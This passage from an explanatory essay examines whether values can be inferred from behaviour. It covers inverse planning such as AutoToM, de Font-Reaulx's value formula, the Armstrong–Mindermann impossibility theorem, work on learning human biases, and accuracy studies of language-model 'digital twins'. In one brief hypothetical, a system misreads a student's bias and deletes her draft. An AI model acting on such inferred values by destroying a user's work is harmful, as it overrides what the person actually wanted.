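In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the list of possible goals themselves. Outside the laboratory, coming up with that list is much of the work. When the friend hesitates over the offer, the observer has to think of the possible reasons, such as that she is worried about her father or hoping for a better salary.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do this work. The language model reads a story and a question, and picks out what the characters did and said. It then decides which mental states to include, such as a goal or a belief, and suggests a few possibilities for each. It also estimates the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs, such as how likely someone with this goal and this belief would be to take this action. An ordinary program combines the estimates. If the answer is still too uncertain,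 the system adds another mental state or an earlier event from the story and tries again. A penalty for each extra mental state limits how many the system adds.

In one example, a florist called Kavya sees a batch of fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them without her knowledge. The system has to infer whether she believes the roses are still fresh. When its model includes only the state of the roses, what Kavya might have seen and her belief, it gives a probability of 50%. The system then adds her goal and her next action, which is to start making a bouquet with those roses. This action is evidence that she thinks they are still fresh.

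Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM averaged 80.9% correct, while GPT-4o, the language model it uses, averaged 63.4% on its own. On one set, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.9%, and on another, with unusually long descriptions, from 44% to 75.5%. When Zhang and colleagues specified the mental states by hand, the average rose only to 82.7%, so specifying them automatically lost very little accuracy. GPT-4o is an old model now, and newer ones may gain less from AutoToM.

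The arithmetic can't correct bad estimates from the language model. Zhang and colleagues report that the model sometimes produces irrelevant possibilities, gives inaccurate probabilities when several possibilities are similar, or leaves out a mental state that matters. The test questions also have definite answers, usually determined by the story. A good score shows that a system can work out what Kavya believes about some roses, but not that it could work out how much the friend would give up to stay near her parents.

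### Values from other values

Inverse planning infers values from actions, so on its own it can't solve the value generalization problem, which concerns values that never show up in actions. De Font-Reaulx proposes applying the same kind of reasoning to values themselves. An observer who sees Miriam get a flu vaccination infers that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having the flu. The observer can then use that value to predict her preferences between things she has never had to choose between. The prediction about the scorpion in the bedroom works the same way.

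De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for how much an outcome *o* is worth to someone:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

The term r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself. The sum runs over the other outcomes, x, that it makes more or less likely. Each one contributes

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) × P(x | o) + V(not x) × P(not x | o)] − [V(x) × P(x | not o) + V(not x) × P(not x | not o)],

which is the expected value, as far as x is concerned, if *o* happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't. The probabilities are the person's own beliefs, whether or not they are true. They also have to describe what *o* would cause. If Miriam's doctor offers vaccinations only in bad flu years, an offer is a sign that her risk is high, but the vaccination doesn't raise it.

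Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and thinks vaccination would reduce her risk from 30% to 10%. Her expected value is −10 × 0.1 = −1 with the vaccination and −10 × 0.3 = −3 without it, so the vaccination is worth +2 before counting its drawbacks. A sore arm would enter the formula through r(o), and an afternoon off work through another Impact term. The table combines these drawbacks into a single number and shows the probability that she goes, calculated with the exponential rule.

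| Cost of getting vaccinated | Net value | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.5 | 68% | 82% | 99% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | −1 | 38% | 27% | 5% |

The cost determines which choice is more likely, and β determines how confident the prediction is. If Miriam heard that this year's vaccine was a poor match and would reduce her risk only from 30% to 25%, its value to her would fall to 0.5. With a cost of 0.5 and β at 1, the probability that she goes would drop from 82% to 50%. A predictor who knew only that she had gone every year would not have predicted this drop. The observer can also work out that a mask that lowers her risk by ten percentage points is worth +1 to her, even without ever having seen her use one.

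If Miriam turned out to be immune, the Impact term for the flu would fall to zero. De Font-Reaulx worries that a program using inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring what someone finds rewarding from their behaviour, would miss this. It might observe her choice and conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. He accepts that the method could avoid this error if it represented how Miriam thinks one thing leads to another. The maze experiments already do this on a small scale, because the alien cares about the gap only as a way to reach its goal. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list one limitation of their program as treating the gem as a final goal, without representing why anyone would want it.

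The exponential rule works less well for the immune Miriam than the formula for V. With a cost of 0.5 and β at 1, it still gives her a 38% chance of going for a pointless injection, because it assumes that small mistakes are common.

### How far the argument reaches

De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values aren't irreducibly complex, contrary to what many AI safety researchers assume. He supports this with neuroscience research that explains motivation through calculations of expected value, but he doesn't test how well his formula predicts anyone's values. Whether language models generalize as the formula describes is a separate question. The formula does reduce the number of things a predictor has to learn, since many values follow from a few. Once we know that someone is a Liverpool fan, for example, we can predict how she'll feel about the striker's knee injury. But we can't get the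 few starting values from the formula, such as wanting Liverpool to score, one of de Font-Reaulx's examples of what people value.

The argument is strongest where nearly everyone shares the values and beliefs involved, but in those cases, as with the scorpion, knowledge of the average person is enough to predict what someone wants. A stranger surely wouldn't want an unheard-of catastrophe, because it would destroy so much that he cares about, and we can predict this too from knowledge of the average person. If two ways of preventing the catastrophe differ in how much they restrict freedom or how much money they cost, people will disagree about which is better, and we can't predict who prefers which from their shared fear of catastrophe.

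When people differ, the formula's predictions are only as good as the numbers put into it. Two people might both think vaccination would reduce their risk of flu from 30% to 10%, and both assign a value of −1 to getting vaccinated, apart from its effect on that risk. If flu is worth −10 to one and −3 to the other, and β is 1, the first gets vaccinated with a probability of 73% and the second with a probability of 40%. A predictor who used the average, −6.5, would give 57% for both.

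It does better when the predictor knows something distinctive about the person. Suppose the friend with the job offer is the one who hardly minds the flu. Her father is ill, and infecting him would be worth −40 to her. If she thinks vaccination would cut the risk of infecting him from 10% to 4%, its value rises by 2.4 and the probability that she gets vaccinated rises from 40% to 88%. The predictor has used her concern for her father to predict a medical decision, though he may have learned of that concern in a conversation about jobs. The extra term would be wrong if the −3 for the flu already included her fear of infecting her father, because the predictor would be counting that fear twice.

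Predicting a choice between conflicting values requires more precise numbers. Say the higher salary is worth +6 to the friend, the more interesting work +2, and living far from her parents −9. Leaving then has a net value of −1, and with β at 1 the probability that she takes the job is 27%. If living far away is worth −7 instead, the net value is +1 and the probability is 73%. In both cases she loves her parents, wants money and enjoys interesting work, so a predictor who knew only what she values would have no reason to favour either answer. He has to know how much of one thing she would give up for another, and under this formula he can learn that only from her choices or by asking her.

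The worst case is when the observer doesn't know what the person believes. Suppose one woman dreads the flu, at −10, but thinks the vaccine would lower her risk only from 30% to 28%. Another hardly minds the flu, at −1, but thinks the vaccine would lower her risk from 30% to 10%. The vaccination is worth 0.2 to each of them, so the formulas predict the same choice for both at any cost and any β. If a doctor convinced both women that the vaccine lowers the risk from 30% to 10%, its value to the first would rise to 2, while its value to the second would stay at 0.2. An observer who had seen only that both refused couldn't tell which of them dreads the flu, but seeing which one changes seats when someone on the train starts coughing would help.

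## Why behaviour alone does not determine a person's values

An observer who watches both women for long enough can find out which of them dreads the flu, but only by assuming that they choose by expected value, apart from random slips. Their behaviour cannot prove this assumption. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without some assumption about how a person turns values into actions, even a complete record of everything she would ever do is compatible with any values.

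### One policy, many explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong split a person into two parts. A reward function gives every action in every situation a number for how good it is by her own standards. A planner is the procedure that takes her from those numbers to her actions, and it contains all her reasoning, biases and lapses. Together they produce her policy, which lists what she would do in every situation:

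planner(reward function) = policy

In the easiest case, the observer already knows the person's whole policy and how the world works. He can predict everything she does, so he would learn nothing by watching her for longer. But he still has to work out the planner and the reward function from the policy, which is like having to name two numbers when all you know is that they multiply to 12.

The proof uses one possible planner, which ignores whatever reward function it receives and always produces this person's policy. Paired with any reward function, this planner predicts her behaviour perfectly, so her behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

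The table applies three such pairs to the friend with the job offer.

| Planner | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Predicted choice | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 1 | 0 | Stays | Helping her stay |
| Stays whatever the options are worth | 0 | 0 | Stays | Nothing, because she doesn't care |
| Takes the worst option | −1 | 0 | Stays | Getting her to leave |

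Several different explanations can fit everything a woman does. One is that she is perfectly rational and everything she does is what she wants, so if she locks herself out of the house, she wanted to be locked out. Another is that she is indifferent to everything, and a third is that she reliably pursues the opposite of what she wants. Each explanation can be extended to every choice in her life without making a wrong prediction. Her friends believe that she cares about her parents and about money and sometimes makes mistakes, which also fits her behaviour, but no better than the other three explanations.

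*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, proves that while every reward function remains possible, no strategy can guarantee an expected loss below half the largest possible loss. Suppose one option is worth 1 to a person and the other −1, and a system meant to help her doesn't know which is which. If it picks one, she may lose two points compared with the better option, which is the largest possible loss. If it tosses a coin, her expected loss is one point whichever option is better. The proof concerns the worst case and doesn't show how likely that case is.

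### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually rule out silly explanations by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a planner and a reward function needs only one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, to produce the policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But each of the three explanations in the table takes only a few lines more than the policy. For the first, the extra lines assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then pick the action with the highest reward. The explanation we want can therefore be at most a few lines shorter than these three.

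An explanation of someone's behaviour that people would accept is probably much longer than the simplest one that fits, although Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this but don't prove it. It has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. To describe fully what those people wanted, an explanation would have to separate the bias from the taste for chocolate. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked about a well-known puzzle involving gambles, participants differed on which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

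The explanation with opposite values is a problem even if this argument fails. If we put a minus sign in front of every value in the explanation we want, and change the planner so that it first reverses the signs again, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. Someone could make the explanation we want the simplest by designing a programming language in which it is a single character, but they would already have to know which explanation was right.

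A commenter suggested that a simplicity rule might still find the preferences of physical people, since a brain that competently seeks good outcomes may be simpler than one that incompetently seeks bad ones. Armstrong answered that a person's preferences are an interpretation that an observer adopts for some purpose, rather than a fact about the world that such a rule could find.

### A perfect predictor still needs a model of mistakes

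Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument about what he calls the easy goal inference problem. In this problem, an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation of what that human wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

Suppose a father loses a game of chess to his six-year-old daughter after leaving his queen undefended. A perfect model of his behaviour would predict the move whether he blundered or was letting her win, but he would have wanted a warning only if it was a blunder. Developers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, but Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to imitate him. To do better than he does by his own standards, the system has to know which of his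 actions are mistakes.

Christiano doubts that writing down a model of human mistakes would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. Our decision-making evolved to help us reproduce, so the most principled answer to what a brain optimises may be "reproductive success", which is not what we want to learn. In narrow tasks, though, a simple assumption about mistakes is often good enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Most drivers want to reach their destination without much trouble. Christiano expects the method to fail for something like designing a city, where it is much harder to tell a mistake from a preference.

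The successes of inverse planning also depend on what the researchers assume. When Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman inferred which restaurants simulated agents preferred, they considered six possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann note that none of the six pursued the opposite of its reward. Even with this restriction, some results could mean either that an agent chose very erratically or that it failed to foresee that it would give in to temptation at the doughnut shop on the way.

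### When the model of the person is wrong

A system with the wrong assumptions can become confident about values the person doesn't have. Steinhardt and Evans describe how this happens when a system misunderstands someone's options, information or long-term plans. If it believes that a man could visit his brother abroad when he can't get a visa, it may conclude that he strongly prefers to stay away. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes he knew the opening hours may infer that he wanted a walk. If someone keeps resetting her passwords because she forgets them, a system that assumes she remembers them may infer that she wants to change them.

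Long-term plans make values hard to infer because a wrong explanation of someone's behaviour can predict it nearly as well as the right one. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her correctly 99% of the time. A system that models her goal correctly could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how she pursues it would put it below 99%. Developers who chose the more accurate system would then choose the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans accept that the system with the right goal might also predict finer details, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam, but they aren't sure this would be enough to offset such errors.

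They also ran a simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day. One program models her as rational apart from random slips. By the sixth day it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, because a rational person would either do it at once or never. When she does it, the program attributes her choices mostly to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. A second program allows for the possibility that Alice gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, so that each morning she would rather start tomorrow. It never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

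In an interview with Daniel Filan, the AI researcher Rohin Shah explained why a program misreads people's values when it assumes that their mistakes are random. If someone makes the same mistake every time, then under this assumption the repetition would be as unlikely as a coin landing tails on every toss. The program instead infers that the person wanted the result, because that explanation is more probable.

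Allowing for a bias when inferring someone's values only helps if it's the one the person actually has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that attributes everything to a weakness for immediate pleasures might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

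A mistake can even be informative if the observer knows what kind of mistake it is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever rewards are near it, so his choice doesn't show which reward he prefers. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so his choice does show his preference.

### People seem to manage it

This may seem absurd, because people infer each other's values from behaviour every day. The friend's neighbours see her drive her father to hospital each week and conclude that she cares about him, and she agrees when they say so. When the job offer arrives, they predict that she'll refuse it, and she does. Spouses and relatives make mistakes, but they do much better than someone who considers every reward function possible. If behaviour were compatible with any values, their success would be a remarkable coincidence.

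Her agreement doesn't refute the theorem, because saying "yes, I care about him" is one more action. Someone who always pursued the opposite of what she wanted would say it too. The neighbours believe her because they assume that people usually know what they care about and say so honestly. This is a normative assumption, meaning a premise about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake, and we can't infer it from behaviour alone.

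Armstrong thinks people get such assumptions from evolution. In his account, each person has something like an empathy module, which estimates what others want, and a prediction module, which uses those estimates to work out what they'll do. The modules are much the same in everybody, and people also apply them to themselves. The neighbours' estimate of the friend's values therefore resembles her own, which is why she agrees with it. Their predictions of her behaviour succeed because the two modules evolved together. So the theorem is compatible with everyday experience, since people share enough of the assumptions needed to infer values from behaviour.

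For people, "she's staying for her father" is a simple explanation, because they already have the modules needed to understand it. An AI system without the modules would have to build them first, so the simpler explanation would be "she wants whatever she does". Armstrong claims that a superintelligent AI could have all of Wikipedia, all social science research and perfect predictions of human behaviour, and still conclude, without being wrong, that humans are fully rational.

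The modules work well in typical situations but would start to fail with people who had radically modified their own minds, or with beings that are part human and part AI. They are also similar, but not identical, across people and cultures. In a study by Miller (1984), Americans tended to explain a person's behaviour by her character, while Indians gave more weight to her circumstances. An American and an Indian who watched the same woman turn down a job could therefore disagree about whether she wanted to.

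Developers may rely on these modules without noticing. Suppose a programmer trains a detector for clickbait, headlines that people click on but wouldn't really want to read. He chooses the examples and adjusts the system until the results look sensible to him. Each step adds his own judgement of what readers really want, though it may feel like ordinary debugging. That does little harm where people agree, but the system may do badly on unfamiliar cases because it has learned from his verdicts without having the module that produced them.

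One commenter compared values to the files on a computer. A physicist could simulate every particle in a computer without mentioning files, and an argument like the theorem would show that she can't deduce the files from the physics. Files are still real at a coarser level of description, and thinking about them is a good way to predict roughly what the computer will do. The commenter thought the same was true of values, and that a loose assumption is enough to find them, such as that people's actions serve their values better than most other possible actions would.

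This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem shows that people have no values. But the commenter's rule is itself a normative assumption, so he and Armstrong agree that a system needs one. The rule eliminates the person who pursues the opposite of what she wants and the one who is indifferent to everything, but not the one whose actions always serve her values perfectly. To rule her out, a system would need a further assumption about which actions are mistakes. People disagree about this, and they can't settle it by looking, as two programmers can settle a disagreement about what is in a file by opening it.

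### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn people's biases from data instead of having a researcher specify them. They simulated 12 kinds of agent moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent was rational. Others saw only nearby rewards, gave in to temptation, or misjudged their chances of slipping. The 12 included a noisy version of each. A neural network modelled the agent's planning by predicting its moves from a map and a reward function. The researchers then inferred the reward function that best explained the agent's moves, and measured how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect by using it.

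Getting around the theorem required assumptions. One was that an agent plans the same way on similar grids. In one version, the system was also given the agent's true rewards on 7,000 grids, used them to learn how the agent plans, and then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. In another version, it knew none of the rewards, but started with a model of a rational planner and adjusted that model to fit the agent's behaviour.

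| Method | Reward collected, average over all agents | Reward collected, rational agent | Rational agent's moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is rational | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume the exponential rule | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
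| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Use an exact planner instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But the most accurate predictor in the table recovered almost none of the agent's reward. Nothing made it start from a rational planner, so it settled on a combination of planner and rewards that produced the right moves. Shah told Filan that its inferred rewards were basically arbitrary, and that a random reward function would also be expected to score about zero on these grids. With the rational agent, the exact planner recovered nearly all of the reward but predicted only a quarter of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good.

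The researchers tested the predictions on new grids with the same rewards but with the walls in different places. A system can therefore adjust its predictions to new circumstances even if the part labelled "reward", read directly, is useless as a guide to what someone wants. Finding the values inside a trained predictor is a separate problem from predicting behaviour.

The networks also lost more by planning imprecisely than they gained by learning biases, as the exact planner's 98.1% shows. Better networks might reduce that loss. The experiment involved no real people, whose biases may differ between tasks, which would undermine the first assumption. Knowing the true rewards for some tasks can be realistic. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers worked out what professional tennis players believed about their serves by assuming that the players wanted to win, although few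 decisions outside sport have such an obvious goal.

### How much later theory recovers

Even when an observer knows exactly how someone plans, her behaviour may be consistent with several reward functions. Suppose the effort of studying tonight has a value of −1 to a student, and studying guarantees that she passes tomorrow's exam, which has a value of +3. If she relaxes, she fails, for a total value of 0. Studying has a net value of +2, so under the exponential rule with β at 1 she studies with a probability of 88%. A second student enjoys studying, at +2, and doesn't care about the exam, so she also studies with a probability of 88%. If the university cancels the exam, the first student's probability of studying falls to 27%, while the second student's stays at 88%.

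*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem, which earlier researchers proved. However much data an observer has, he can shift value in his model between an action and the situation it leads to, and the model will still predict the same behaviour. Unlike the problem of unknown mistakes, this one has a remedy. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments, such as with and without an exam, can determine her rewards up to a constant. They also report that some predictions about new situations are the same under all the remaining reward functions, so an observer doesn't always need to know which is right. But the survey covers methods that assume people maximise expected reward, and the Armstrong–Mindermann result puts that assumption in doubt.

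*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that the observed person behaves optimally. The researchers observe several imperfect people who share a goal, and set in advance a limit on how far each person could fall short of the best possible behaviour. Each limit rules out the reward functions under which that person would fall further short than the limit allows. With enough varied people, the remaining reward functions can come close to those that fit ideal behaviour, even if nobody in the group is near ideal. However, a reward function that gives everything the same value always remains, because nobody can fall short by it, and the researchers need extra rules to exclude it. The limits are themselves normative assumptions, because saying that a person falls at most 10% short of her goals requires some idea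 of what those goals are.

Other recent papers have a more modest goal. Because recovering the exact rewards can be impossible, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for rewards that lead to approximately the same strategic behaviour as the true ones in two-player games. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's beliefs about how the world works, which behaviour also only partly determines. It examines which actions the agent might take in a new situation, given that uncertainty. If a system has to act on someone's behalf and knows that she could react in several very different ways, that may be a good reason to ask her first.

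### Could human text supply the assumptions?

Much of the text that language models learn from describes what people wanted and the mistakes they made. If Armstrong is right about the empathy module, this text contains an enormous number of the module's judgments, and a model trained on it learns to predict many of them, including that a woman who locked herself out didn't mean to.

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* explains why a system can't infer a person's values from her behaviour alone. Her values and biases together determine her policy but can't be deduced from it, so they contain more information than the policy does. The missing information has to come from normative assumptions. The post suggests that an AI that already understood human concepts might need only a short instruction, such as to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true.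 One reply in the discussion was that this wouldn't produce the right assumptions but would probably come much closer than other approaches.

Writing is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. A system could predict every sentence people write about their regrets and still treat those sentences as mere sounds that humans make. The words "take it as roughly true" turn a prediction about what people would call a mistake into a standard for what is one. Developers have to add that step through training or instructions. This looks much easier when the system can already predict what people would call a mistake than when somebody has to write a theory of human error from scratch, as Christiano feared. This conclusion rests on argument rather than experiment.

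A model that learned from the empathy module's verdicts would probably share its limits. People have written a lot about jealousy and unpaid debts, but very little about choices that no human has faced yet. They also lie about their motives and flatter themselves. Where they disagree about what counts as a mistake, the text contains both sides. A model may well learn that most people who give up money to stay near a sick parent don't regard it as an error. But if the friend's sister thinks she is staying out of guilt, and her oldest friend thinks she is staying out of love, the model's training text will contain thousands of stories that support each view.

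## How well language models predict particular people

To tell whether the friend stays because of guilt or love, a predictor needs information about her, not just general text about families. Researchers have given language models information about thousands of real people, asked the models to answer questions as those people would, and compared the models' answers with the people's own. A model used this way is a person simulation, which much of the literature calls a "digital twin".

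### How a person simulation is built

Researchers collect information about a person, ranging from demographics such as age, race and party to hundreds of survey answers or the transcript of a long interview. They give the model this text, followed by a question the person has answered separately, and tell it to answer as she would. They usually don't retrain the model, so only the text differs from person to person. They have to leave out her answer to that question, and to any nearly identical one, because the model could copy it.

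A simulation's score depends a lot on how researchers count correct answers. When a question has a few fixed answers, they usually count exact matches. On numerical scales, they often give credit for near misses. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives a simulation 83% if it answers 6 and the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, because it missed by one step out of a possible six. Under this rule, a simulation that answers 4 to every question scores at least 50%.

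Researchers can also correlate the simulations' answers with the people's separately for each question, so that knowing the average answer doesn't help. Some studies ask the same people the same questions again a few weeks later, then divide the simulations' accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers.

### Simulations from interviews, surveys and experiments

The best-known simulations come from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting with their life stories. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances, completed a personality questionnaire and played games for real money. They repeated the survey, questionnaire and games two weeks later.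 In the first version of the study, the simulations reproduced people's survey answers about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers after two weeks. The researchers have since rerun the simulations with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5.

| Predictor | Survey answers predicted exactly | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
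| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The interview gave the model information about individuals, since it improved on guessing the most common answer by ten percentage points. Demographics hardly helped. Park and colleagues also asked the model the same questions without telling it anything about the person. The demographic simulations matched these default answers 75% of the time and the person's actual answers only 61%, which suggests the model was partly projecting its own answers onto people. With the interview and survey answers, the simulations matched the person 73% of the time and the default 64%.

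Some of the model's accuracy came from looking up answers in the interviews. They contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, even though the researchers had removed questions that overlapped with the interview. For about four in ten, the model could infer a likely answer from the interview. For example, a participant who says she is enrolled in school probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of the transcript.

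The simulations did much worse at predicting people's choices in the games. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone who has no say. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed people's choices by an average of 0.27 when given demographics and 0.29 when given the interview and survey answers. Guessing the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and guessing that people would repeat their earlier choices missed by 0.21. So two-hour interviews about people's lives didn't help the model predict how they would treat another person when it cost them money. The simulations also behaved too much like people who care only about their earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour under different incentives.

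Toubia and colleagues (2025) built simulations of people from surveys alone. Their dataset, Twin-2K-500, contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The simulations were about 72% accurate at predicting people's answers, or 88% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers when asked again.

Both projects collected new data, whereas Kinzinger and Hartmann used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has followed people for 41 years and asks about topics such as work, family and household equipment. They simulated 500 participants on 183 questions, using three open models and varying how much information each model received. The best accuracy was 78.8%, counting near misses as partly correct. The best correlation, calculated for each question and then averaged, was 0.59, which is high for this kind of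 test. Both results came from models that received the person's past answers as a raw dialogue rather than a written summary, and that reasoned before answering.

Another approach is to train a model on how people behave in experiments. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur, a version of the open model Llama 3.1, on ten million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, this improved its predictions for people who weren't in the training data and for new kinds of task. The training data list each person's choices in order, so Centaur can learn a lot about how people typically play a given game. This is useful to psychologists, but it doesn't necessarily tell us what any one player cares about.

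### When the questions are new

Tianyi Peng and colleagues gave the Twin-2K-500 simulations a harder test in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They compared the simulations with 1,784 of the original participants in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes. The correlation between simulations and people averaged only about 0.2 across the outcomes, so the simulations explained roughly 4% of the differences between people on a typical question.

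Kinzinger and Hartmann report that simulations given a person's full survey history scored 74.8% for accuracy, compared with 74.6% when given only demographics and 73.4% when given no information about the person. Random answers scored 62.9%. Most of the model's improvement over random guessing therefore came from knowing how people in general tend to answer.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data and reached a similar conclusion. The simulations could reproduce an experiment's average effect but gave little information about who differed from the average. That might be enough for a company that wants to know whether a new label sells more jam, but it would be little help to someone choosing a jam for his mother.

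People's ordinary writing may be even less informative than their survey answers. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The models weren't consistently more accurate with the posts than without them. They did best for people near the middle of each trait, where a guess close to the average is nearly right. The models were GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, which are all old now, so this result may not hold for newer ones.

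### Splitting an answer into its parts

A simulation can score high on accuracy by predicting how people generally answer. A low correlation may mean that the simulation lacks information about the person, or that her answers vary too much from day to day for anyone to predict. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) separate these possibilities in *Item-Mean Surrogates* by splitting each answer into parts.

Suppose the friend with the job offer rates two statements from 0 to 100: "I would move far away for a much better salary" and "The government should spend more on care for old people". If we could ask her many times, without her remembering her earlier answers, her ratings would average 20 and 85. On the day of the survey she gives 30 and 80.

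| | Moving for a salary | Spending on care |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer of all participants (item mean) | 60 | 55 |
| Her answer on the day | 30 | 80 |
| Her individual deviation | −30 | +25 |
| Stable part of the deviation | −40 | +30 |
| Noise | +10 | −5 |
| Her average stable deviation over both questions | −5 | −5 |
| What is left of the stable part, specific to the question | −35 | +35 |

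Her answer about moving is 60 − 5 − 35 + 10 = 30. The 60 is common to everybody. The −5 is her slight tendency to give lower answers than other people, whatever the question. The −35 reflects what her friends know about her and a stranger doesn't. The +10 is noise, perhaps from a bad day at work.

Someone who predicts the item mean for both questions misses her answers by 30 and 25 points. Someone who also knows that she tends to answer a bit low predicts 55 and 50 and misses by 25 and 30, which is no better overall. Only the signal specific to each question improves the predictions much. Someone who knew all of the stable part of her answers would predict 20 and 85 and miss by 10 and 5.

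Researchers can't ask a person the same question hundreds of times without the person remembering earlier answers. In Twin-2K-500, however, the same people answered 49 suitable questions twice, about four weeks apart. Using data from all the participants, Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61.2% of the variance in individual deviations was stable, which is the test–retest ceiling. Of those 61.2 percentage points, 54.8 were specific to the question and only 6.4 came from a general tendency to answer high or low.

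### How much of the individual the models recover

Ahn and colleagues applied this approach to four sets of predictions: those for Twin-2K-500, those for the 19 new studies by Peng's group, GPT-3's predictions of attitudes in a 2016 US election survey, and a model's predictions for 40 social science experiments after other researchers had trained it on 170 others.

| Data and model | Accuracy of the simulation | Accuracy of the item mean | Share of individual deviations explained |
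|---|---|---|---|
| Peng's 19 studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 experiments, trained Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

In all four cases, predicting the average of the other participants' answers would have been more accurate than using the simulation of the person. The simulations did capture some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions in Peng's studies so that each went to the wrong person, the share explained fell from 4.4% to practically zero. But the simulations also had to estimate the averages, and in those studies the estimates were off by 8.6 points out of 100 on a typical question, which was too large an error for the information about individuals to offset.

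The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the item mean only exists once other people have answered the question. It can't be used for options no one has faced yet, such as the unprecedented outcomes in the value generalization problem. For those, a language model's guess at the average may be the best available, and it is a decent one. In Peng's studies, the simulations' average answers correlated with people's at 0.77.

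In Twin-2K-500, the models' simulations recovered about a tenth of the stable signal specific to each question. People's own answers from four weeks earlier recovered 58%, and would have recovered more if those answers hadn't contained noise. Most of what the models missed was therefore predictable in principle.

More information about the person helped only slightly. In Peng's studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the deviations with no information about the person, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full survey history. The history contained predictive information that the model didn't use. From the same records, ridge regression, a standard statistical method, explained 9.0% in these studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500. It had the advantage of being trained on other people's answers to the target questions, but still fell far short of 61.2%.

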